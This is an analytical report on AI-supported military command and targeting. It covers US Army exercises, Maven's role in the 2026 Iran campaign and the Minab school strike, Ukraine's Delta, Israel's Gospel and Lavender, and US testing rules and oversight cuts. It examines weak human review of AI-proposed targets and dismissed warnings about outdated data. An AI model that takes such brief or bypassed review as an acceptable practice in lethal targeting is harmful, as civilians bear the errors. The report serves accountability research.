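| Warfighter Exercise 26-03, March | V Corps and allied partners | Simulate a defence of NATO's eastern flank with Maven | "Tangible" benefits, no figures | Blanco, for V Corps |
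| Operation Courage Lethality, April | I Corps units in five US states and Australia | Direct long-range attacks from dispersed headquarters | About seven seconds from detection to decision in air defence | Marshall, for I Corps |
| Lightning Surge 3, May | 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental US | Combine sensors, artillery and airspace control | Systems worked together, no figures | DVIDS |

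The seven-second figure from Courage Lethality comes from an air-defence officer describing the protection of a base. It is not the time I Corps took to plan its long-range attacks in the exercise, which simulated a battle across the South China Sea, according to *LANPAC 2026* (Lacdan, 2026). Marshall does not give an earlier time for comparison, the number of engagements or the error rate. Seven seconds is long enough to accept or reject a label on a screen, but too short to telephone another unit and ask whether it has an aircraft in the area.

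V Corps's exercise supported a NATO regional strategy, but its results come from the American corps, not the alliance. Major Jeffrey Wilson, one of the corps's analysts, said that AI tools need inputs, definitions and data that match how the unit works, and may otherwise produce inconsistent or unusable output. If he is right, a success at V Corps is only weak evidence that the same software will help another headquarters.

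### When the network fails

Commanders expect an enemy to jam their links, and the trials tested several kinds of backup. In Lightning Surge 2, a private 5G network carried orders to the guns, with satellite radios in reserve. In Ivy Mass, some vehicles served as "hubs" with enough computing power to run applications locally when they lost contact with the wider network. The XVIII Airborne Corps tested a ranked list of four routes for large streams of data in its spring 2026 Scarlet Dragon exercise, according to Breaking Defense's *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). Officers could not discuss the details because the exercise is classified.

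It is less clear how hard anyone tested these backups. *Army Modernization* (GAO, 2026), from the US Congress's audit office, cites a report by the Army's test command on an Ivy Sting exercise held in January and February. The testers judged the communications links resilient but "not stressed to the fullest capacity", and left simulated network failures between the data layer and the cloud to later events. At Capstone 6, simulation staff could raise the volume of messages on the network as if more units were fighting. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that they hoped to have a fuller model of electronic and other non-explosive attacks ready by the next experiment. Some of the most realistic failures of the exercise were thus unplanned ones caused by the desert heat.

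A local hub keeps the software running but can't keep its data current. An officer of the XVIII Airborne Corps told Breaking Defense that, even without jamming, supply reports are 18 to 24 hours old by the time they reach corps level. Suppose a battery reports 120 shells and fires 100 a day. When its report arrives, it has between 20 and 45 left, but the corps's software still plans with 120. If the link then fails for twelve hours, the battery may run out while the map still shows it as well supplied.

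An exercise could measure this kind of error. The organisers at Fort Irwin could disconnect half the brigades for six hours, record what staff at every headquarters believed about their units' positions and stocks, and compare this with the truth. The brigades that stayed connected would be the control group these trials have lacked.

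## AI-supported command in war: Iran, Ukraine and Gaza

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, tested AI-supported command against an enemy that could act freely. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System across the whole theatre. By 9 April it had counted more than 13,000 targets struck, 1,000 of them on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). Ukraine and Israel have used AI quite differently. Journalists have learned more about how Israeli officers reviewed targets than about how American officers did.

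### What Maven did in the Iran campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Central Command had already used Maven to detect targets before this war. In February 2024, after American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, the command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that image recognition had helped to find them. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, describes this as the first time the US military had made such a statement about particular strikes.

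Public accounts of the Iran campaign list Maven's functions but do not say how many targets passed through each one. Those numbers matter because many first-day targets in a planned campaign are fixed sites that intelligence agencies have listed for years, and software can rank such a site and match it to a missile without having found it. Detection matters more for a mobile launcher that comes out of a tunnel on the tenth day, because it may determine whether anyone attacks the launcher at all.

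Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, wrote on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system. His statement fits the approval steps built into Maven, but it leaves out who approved each kind of target and how much of the evidence they saw.

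Critics quoted in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* say that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. The pace of the campaign alone does not prove them right. Ten officers, each reviewing targets for 12 hours a day, would have had 21 minutes per target on an ordinary day of 342 targets and about seven minutes on a day of 1,000. Staff could also have examined many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. But if two officers did most of the work, the average on an ordinary day falls to about four minutes. Nobody outside the military knows how many reviewers there were.

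The role of language models is even less clear. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven could search large collections of intelligence reports and draft summaries or courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck about the same number that day. Commanders are unlikely to have attacked everything a model suggested and nothing else, so some accounts have probably confused Claude's role with that of Maven as a whole.

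Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. Maven's peak daily use rose by 4,425 percent, from roughly 440 million tokens to about 20 billion. Classified use of the system, by whatever measure the Pentagon applied, rose by only 89 percent from one month to the next. Most of the growth in tokens therefore probably came from heavier use per person, for example from agents that read long documents repeatedly. Breaking Defense puts a heavy civilian user at up to 250,000 tokens a day, so 20 billion would correspond to 80,000 such users, or to far fewer people running inefficient agents. Token counts measure how much text the models process, so they don't show whether the output was useful.

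### Munitions and computing power

The campaign drew attention to resupply. At the conference Harper covered in September, Stanley said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last and asked whether its supply chains could support a similar effort for months or years. At the same average pace, a 90-day campaign would strike about 31,000 targets and a 180-day campaign about 62,000. Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data back to factories and their suppliers. Epic Fury supports the ammunition studies' earlier argument that faster targeting moves the bottleneck to resupply, although the Pentagon has not published how many weapons the campaign used or how close any stock came to running out.

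Computing power was the other constraint. Stanley said in May that his biggest fear was the department failing to keep up with demand, not the adversary. The department has since asked Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, which would build data centres that the government owns and contractors operate. The Pentagon also wants computing capacity inside its most important theatres and in containers close to the fighting.

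Demand rose 45-fold because a war had started, so any computing shortage would affect a theatre headquarters just when its staff relied on the software most. Matching aircraft to targets takes much less computing than running thousands of language-model agents. If both share the same machines, a commander needs a rule for which one slows down first.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Families were hurrying to the school to take their children home, according to an Independent article that Newswav republished as *Old intelligence and AI?*.

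The death toll remains uncertain. The next day, Iranian state media reported about 150 dead, and they soon raised the figure to 168, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in Iron Mountain Daily News (2026), but there was no public list of names at first. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had died. Airwars researchers then spent months identifying the dead from public sources. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100. This figure is the best documented because Airwars published names and ages. The higher totals include adults and come from a government at war, but they may still be correct.

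The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Investigators at Bellingcat, a group that analyses public images, located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base that day, and munitions experts matched photographed fragments to Tomahawk parts. Just Security points out that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate the missile. Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

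Public knowledge of what went wrong comes only from leaks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that Central Command officers had created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The school building had once belonged to the base. The agency's records still labelled it a military target, although by then its walls were blue and pink (The New York Times, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, 2026). The Washington Post's sources said that the building was on an American target list, possibly as a factory (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

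Two later reports suggest that the military had the means to catch the error. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note, but it sat in a system that did not connect with the one the targeting staff used. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting platform to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the sources believed that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike. The two accounts are compatible, because staff could have bypassed a warning about the record's age without seeing the analyst's note.

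If so, the check that failed would have taken little time. A school does not move, so this target did not require a decision in seconds. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target's record with recent imagery, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. Even rechecking only the buildings whose records were more than a few years old would have given the staff a good chance of noticing a school painted in bright colours.

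#### Whether an AI tool contributed

Officials told the Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause of the strike and that ordinary human error was probably to blame, according to the Oman Observer's version of *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans. These sources were anonymous and spoke before the inquiry had finished. They may have wanted to protect Maven, although some officials had a motive to blame Claude, because the Pentagon was then in a public dispute with Anthropic.

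Their statements mostly address whether software mistook a school for a military building. The reported DIA label makes that unlikely, because the mistake was already in the database. Maven could still have passed on the error by ranking the target, pairing it with a missile or presenting it to an officer among hundreds of others, but no public evidence settles whether it did.

The accounts also leave open the opposite possibility, that the military used too little of its software's capability. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such errors are preventable because platforms of this kind can flag old data. Armed forces also buy Maven for tasks like connecting the analyst's note to the target record. By November, Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).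 But a warning is no protection if staff under pressure are allowed to dismiss it without giving a reason. A system could instead hold back any target with an expired record until a named officer confirms the building's current use.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a series of similar errors. An American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Both happened before Maven spread through the Pentagon's commands. Crootof is right that asking whether a human or a machine erred distracts from who maintained the records and set the rules. But the number of targets also matters. If one target in a thousand rests on a serious mistake, a campaign against 13,000 targets will contain about 13 such mistakes, while a staff that could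 handle only 1,300 targets would make one or two.

#### The Pentagon's account

The Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months after the strike. President Trump said of the missile, "I don't think it was us." In March the White House said the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had cut back the department's work on preventing civilian harm, criticised "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began, according to the same report.

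Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress in May that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active missile base. The preliminary findings instead describe the school as next to the base and no longer part of it. Even if Cooper were right, attackers would have had to take precautions for the children inside. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

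According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that the command then held on to it. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026), more than two dozen senators demanded the full findings and an unclassified version by 20 July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises an October Bloomberg story, which reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the investigation report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. The delay affects accountability, and it also matters because headquarters that use the same databases could have been learning from the findings since April.

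### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is mainly a system for sharing information, and only some parts of it use AI. It began with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of drone operators and programmers, and the defence ministry later took over its development. The government approved it for the armed forces in February 2023. Soldiers open Delta in a web browser on a laptop or tablet and see a map of friendly and enemy positions.

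If a drone crew finds a Russian gun behind a tree line, it marks the gun's position, type and time of sighting on a shared map. A neighbouring brigade can see the gun on the map even if the two units have never spoken, and an artillery battery within range may take the target. A headquarters can watch the drone's live video to check whether the gun has moved. All of this would work without machine learning, provided people enter reports promptly and remove old ones.

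Ukraine uses an image-recognition program called Avengers to search video feeds for vehicles and highlight them for a person to check. In 2024 the defence ministry said that Avengers detected about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. At that rate it would detect 624,000 a year, many more vehicles than Russia has at the front, so the figure must include repeated sightings of the same ones. It indicates how much material the program filters, but doesn't measure how many vehicles Ukraine would have missed without it.

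Camouflage limits what such programs can find. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker interviewed by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are hidden. In Pentagon data from 2024, which the article cites for comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Newer models may do better, but Russian crews are also improving their camouflage.

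Delta's effect on the war is hard to separate from the effect of cheap drones. Ukraine has far more cameras over the front than it had in 2022, so its units would find more targets even with paper maps. Sharing a map also creates a security risk, because an intruder who gains access to it can see where every unit on it is. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported an attempt to infect Delta users' computers through messages about expired security certificates.

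Ukraine has a record of confirmed hits, and no comparable record is public for the Iran campaign. Ukrainian units submit video of their hits, and officials award points that the units can exchange for drones and other equipment. This gives the armed forces thousands of confirmed results to compare with the original detections. However, the points may also steer crews towards targets that earn more or film well, over a supply route whose loss would hurt the enemy more.

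### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that Gospel produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. Israel attacked about half of those. Kochavi was comparing ordinary years with an 11-day war, when far more analysts were presumably at work, so the software accounts for only part of the increase.

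In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender based on testimony from six intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. The officers said Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked up to 37,000 people at its peak, with the number depending on where the military set the threshold. Another program reportedly alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home.

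The officers said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If this rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The true number could be higher, because the result depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted such people as correct identifications.

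The most disturbing claim came from an officer who described spending about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, an organisation could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours of work. More important, confirming that a target was a man could not reveal whether the software had confused him with a militant of the same name, or whether he had inherited a militant's telephone. Spending ten minutes on the same check would not have caught these errors, but consulting an independent source might have, even for 20 seconds.

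The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it complied with international law and Israeli directives. The two accounts overlap more than they appear to, because a database that combines sources and produces a score can function as a list of suspects, whatever its official purpose. They differ mainly on what analysts did next, and a rule requiring independent examination does not show that analysts followed it.

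In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked up to 20 civilian lives. It also found that the military often estimated the number of civilians near a target from telephone use in the wider area, without watching the building. The Washington Post reported the same month that Israeli commanders had argued about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether it received enough scrutiny. The military told the Post that its tools had made the process more accurate. Human Rights Watch had concluded in September that the tools relied on incomplete data and rough approximations.

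None of these investigations had access to the software or a full set of target files, but several groups of reporters found officers who described very rapid target production and loosened rules. There is much less evidence for the 90 percent and 20-second figures.

### How the three cases differ

| | Iran (Maven) | Ukraine (Delta) | Gaza (Gospel and Lavender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of command | Theatre headquarters | From small units to the general staff | National intelligence and the commands that ordered strikes |
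| Tempo | About 342 targets struck a day | About 12,000 detections a week in 2024, including repeats | 100 targets a day in 2021; up to 37,000 people marked in the later war |
| Data | Many sources, but at least one badly outdated record | Fresh video of hidden and moving equipment | Surveillance data used to infer who belongs to a group |
| Human review | A person decides, according to Cooper; time unpublished | A person checks the highlighted object | About 20 seconds, according to one officer; an independent examination, according to the military |

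The rows on tempo measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the three systems by speed. The differences in data are more useful for understanding what human review can achieve. A Ukrainian soldier can check a box around a truck by looking at the truck. An officer in Central Command can check a label on a building against recent imagery, if the staff has made it available. Membership in Hamas is not visible in an image, so checking a Lavender score required an Israeli officer to examine the intelligence behind it, which takes much longer.

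A brigade close to the fighting often knows within minutes whether it hit a real gun, but a more distant theatre headquarters may never learn from its own sensors that a building it destroyed was in civilian use. Theatre-wide systems therefore depend more on the quality of old records and receive less of the feedback that would correct those records.

### Why a wartime result is hard to credit to AI

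CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Earlier campaigns make this doubtful as a general claim. A US Air Force summary of the 2003 invasion of Iraq counted nearly 20,000 aim points struck in about a month, or more than 600 a day. One target can contain several aim points, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The Iraq figure still shows that a large air force with large staffs could sustain a very high tempo without this software. Maven may have let fewer people do the work, but the Pentagon has not published how many people were involved.

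The strikes of February 2024 also suggest that the software alone does not explain the number of targets hit. Central Command already had Maven then, but it hit about 85 targets in one night because the government had ordered only a limited reprisal. Two years later, under orders to fight a war, it hit more than ten times as many in a day, with more aircraft, more missiles and months of preparation. Isolating the software's effect would require a similar campaign without it, and no commander would give up a useful tool in wartime to allow that comparison.

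Much of the published evidence also comes from the same few people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treat Maven as a key enabler of the tempo in Iran, but their sources for this are news reports and Central Command's own statements. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance during the war, and wrote that one could assume the system played a central role. That assumption is reasonable, but publications that merely repeat it do not add evidence for it.

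Officials have released figures for targets, users and tokens, all of which rose, but not for mistaken detections, refused recommendations or strikes on empty buildings. The unreleased figures may also be good, and secrecy has a real purpose during a conflict. But without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a system makes few errors or its errors remain classified. In Gaza, the available evidence is partly skewed towards criticism, since the officers who talk to journalists may be those whom the practice troubled most.

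Even a complete count of targets would not measure success. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gives the aim as dismantling the Iranian regime's security apparatus, with priority for places that pose an imminent threat. Suppose one staff strikes 300 sites in a day, half of them abandoned, while another strikes 200, of which 180 are in use. The first reports a 50 percent higher tempo but does less damage to the enemy, because only 150 of its sites are in use. Faster software could produce either result, depending on how current its records are.

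Central Command could answer part of the question from data it already holds. It could use Maven's logs to measure how long each approval took. Analysts not involved in the strikes could take a random sample of the 13,000 targets, compare each target's record at the time of approval with what was really there, and sort the results by whether software or a person proposed the target. A sample of 400 would estimate the overall share of wrong targets to within about five percentage points. That is too coarse to measure errors as rare as one in a thousand, so the analysts would also need to examine every target whose record had passed its review date. Errors like the one at Minab would be most likely among those targets.

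## Official rules, test reports and audits

Outsiders cannot read Maven's logs, but several US government offices have the authority to examine military software and publish some of what they find.

### Who decides that a system is fit to use

No single official makes this decision. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, distinguishes developmental testers, who check whether a system meets its design requirements, from operational testers, who check whether it does what its users need. For example, software that assigns interceptors to missiles might meet a requirement to answer within two seconds but fail in operation because tired crews cannot see which place it has left undefended.

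Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The services run most operational tests themselves, and DOT&E oversees the tests of programmes on its oversight list. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren and Norcross (2026), two Democrats on the armed services committees, point out that the director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. In principle, a service therefore cannot keep a bad result from Congress.

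Another official decides whether to grant the software "authority to operate" on a military network. This decision mainly concerns security, so a program that recommends the wrong targets could still be approved. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, estimates that the process routinely takes three to six months or longer in every service, although the January 2026 AI strategy sets a goal of having new models in use within 30 days of release. In the Army, approval for an office network does not cover devices in the field, which need a separate assessment.

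Someone outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field a system. Richard and colleagues explain that this person weighs the testers' judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. Fielding a system that did badly in tests can be reasonable in a war, because software that finds half of the enemy's launchers may be better than none, but a commander who accepts that risk needs to know how many launchers the system misses.

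### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the Department of Defense's main policy on weapons that can act by themselves. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous.

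Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They must also pass rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests. According to the Department of Defense's announcement of the directive, senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless a specific exemption applies. The phrase "appropriate levels" sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for an approval.

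According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target. Suppose software picks out a building from thousands, an officer approves it, and a cruise missile flies there. The missile is semi-autonomous because an operator formally selected the target. The rule on human judgement applies to the missile, but the senior review does not, and the software that found the building is not a weapon under these definitions. The Pentagon says Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, which would put that project on the same side of the boundary.

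CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The review would then cover the stage where much of the choice of targets is made. But the rule could also cover so many programs, including databases and weather forecasts that feed into a strike, that senior officials could not review every update. A narrower rule might cover only software that ranks or proposes targets.

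On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum also reversed several Biden administration oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

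A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing or reduced human judgement. Gallego wanted to keep safeguards such as limits on where a weapon can operate, a way to stop it, and resistance to enemy manipulation. Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but the Pentagon could also use each one to remove a safeguard.

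Congress may write some of these rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### The law of war and international commitments

The law of war applies to an attack no matter how the attacker found the target. Suppose a headquarters wants to destroy an ammunition store beside a clinic. Under the rule of distinction, it may attack the store, which is a military objective, but not the clinic. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires the staff to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons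 and times that reduce the harm, and to call off the attack if the building turns out not to be an ammunition store. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that states these duties most fully, but it accepts the basic principles as binding.

Software can help with distinction if its records are current. It can estimate how many people are likely to be in the clinic at night, but proportionality also requires someone to judge how much the ammunition matters. The duty of precaution may become more demanding as the software improves, because "feasible" depends on what a force can do. A staff that can compare every target with last week's imagery in an hour has little excuse for skipping the check.

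Armed forces have turned these duties into different policies. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes three among Australia's partners on the human role, all based on the same law. The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels" from its directive. The article also offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

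In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or are meant to attack people. It is less strict about decision-support systems. In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, it accepted that such systems could help commanders comply with the law, provided they support human decisions and do not replace them.

No treaty deals specifically with AI in command and control. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 governments endorsed it. It calls for testing, training and senior oversight of the riskiest uses, but it isn't binding and nobody inspects compliance. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present endorsed a new set of principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

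### The manual for testing AI

DOT&E's 2024 manual 5000.101 covers the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. One of its central requirements is that the government test a model on data the contractor did not use to train it. A model trained on the test pictures may detect the launchers in them but miss launchers in new pictures. The manual also uses "data cards" to describe datasets, but Courtney notes that no binding standard governs how testers fill in these cards or label the data. If one service labels every vehicle a "truck" and another distinguishes fuel trucks from missile carriers, the second must relabel the first's pictures before using them in a test.

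The services also disagree on how much evidence is enough. Each can require an assurance case, which sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument linking the two. According to Courtney, each service sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and tests against deliberate attack. For example, one service might accept 59 trials without a failure, enough for 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 percent, while another demands 299, enough for the same confidence that it is at most 1 percent. Both could report "95 percent confidence", so a theatre headquarters that combines software from both could not easily tell which program had passed the harder test.

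Courtney still treated the manual as current in April 2026, but it may soon change. In the DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, the acting director, Carroll Quade, promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. DOT&E wants to use more data from contractors' own tests and from early versions already in operation. This would save time and give testers evidence from real conditions, but it would weaken the manual's main safeguard if contractors' results replaced independent tests instead of adding to them.

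The Air Force and MIT wrote a guidebook that takes programme managers from defining a problem to specifying what a contractor must deliver, but programme offices use it inconsistently because it is only advice. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write firmer, department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models.

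### What auditors and testers found

In January 2023 GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the Pentagon had not yet decided which existing systems would contribute to its joint command-and-control effort or what it still needed to develop. Six years into the effort, and more than a year after the Pentagon declared its "minimum viable capability", GAO (2025) reported that the services were still working "largely in isolation and without clear goals". The effort's leaders told the auditors that several of the main obstacles were outside their remit, and officials knew of nobody else dealing with them, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*. GAO made three recommendations, including a framework to guide investment and measure progress, without which neither the Pentagon nor Congress could tell how far the work had come.

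These audits examine management rather than performance. Maven spread to every combatant command while GAO was criticising the joint effort, so officers evidently found a use for it. A programme with excellent plans could still contain a model that mistakes buses for launchers. GAO can learn from documents and interviews that nobody is responsible for a problem, but it would need detection records and approval times to judge how well the software works in a war.

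In December 2025, GAO reported on the Pentagon's test policies and recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases, testing in repeated rounds, and consulting users throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had addressed none of them as of 12 August 2026. Involving testers early matters for AI command software because they need the system to record what it recommended and why, and this is hard to add later.

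DOT&E is the office best placed to judge performance, but its public reports contain little about the newest command systems. Its fiscal 2025 report has chapters on older ones, such as the Global Command and Control System and the Army's Command Post Computing Environment, but does not list Maven or NGC2 among its department-wide or Army programmes. They may still have been tested. The order to make Maven a program of record came only in March 2026, and any assessment of it may be classified. When the Department of War launched Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but did not name the office responsible or say whether it would publish the results.

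The closest public example of DOT&E reporting on a complex command network concerns the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, which connects the tools used by US cyber forces. DOT&E could not make even a preliminary judgement of the architecture's effectiveness, or evaluate how well it would withstand a cyberattack, because nobody had collected enough data. It repeated a recommendation from its two previous annual reports to finish the requirements for the architecture as a whole, without which testers can hardly judge whether it works.

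### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut DOT&E's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the posts by unit, but those from before the order add up to only 89, so the 126 probably includes posts missing from the list.

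| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit recovered almost completely, while the land unit regained one post. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order also abolished the directorate for networked, space and missile-defence systems and the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. These directorates probably had DOT&E's most relevant expertise for AI in command and control.

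In his memo, Hegseth predicted savings of $300 million a year and an improvement in "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". In November 2025 he said more broadly that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This has some merit, since soldiers can also die because a useful system arrives late. But to make that trade sensibly, a commander needs to know how large the acquisition risk is, which DOT&E is responsible for measuring.

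Critics say the Pentagon never did the analysis to support its cuts to DOT&E. Lawmakers Warren and Norcross complain that by May 2026 the Pentagon had given no justification for the cuts and DOT&E had missed a deadline to tell Congress how they affected its testing. They want the cuts reversed and object to the loss of senior civilian deputies, whose rank had helped the office deal with generals on more equal terms.

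DOT&E's oversight list, which had contained between 237 and 266 programmes since 2021, fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, gives a different count, from 251 to 152. The staff cuts explain only part of the fall, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post, excluding the front office, rose from about 3.7 before the order to 4.6 in January 2026.

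GAO reports that the staff also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because the contractor ran the database. Staff told GAO that they now oversee more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this makes troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff have an interest in a larger office, but the lost access and the staffing figures do not depend on their opinion. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes, and Military Times notes that GAO identified no case in which an undetected fault had reached troops. Such cases would be hard to find in the first year, especially if fewer people are looking for them.

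The middle tier of acquisition, a quicker route for buying weapons, widens the gap. DOT&E had only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes on its oversight list in February 2026, and its staff fear that the services will use this route to avoid operational tests. GAO made no formal recommendations this time, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes and whether the Pentagon should own its test database.

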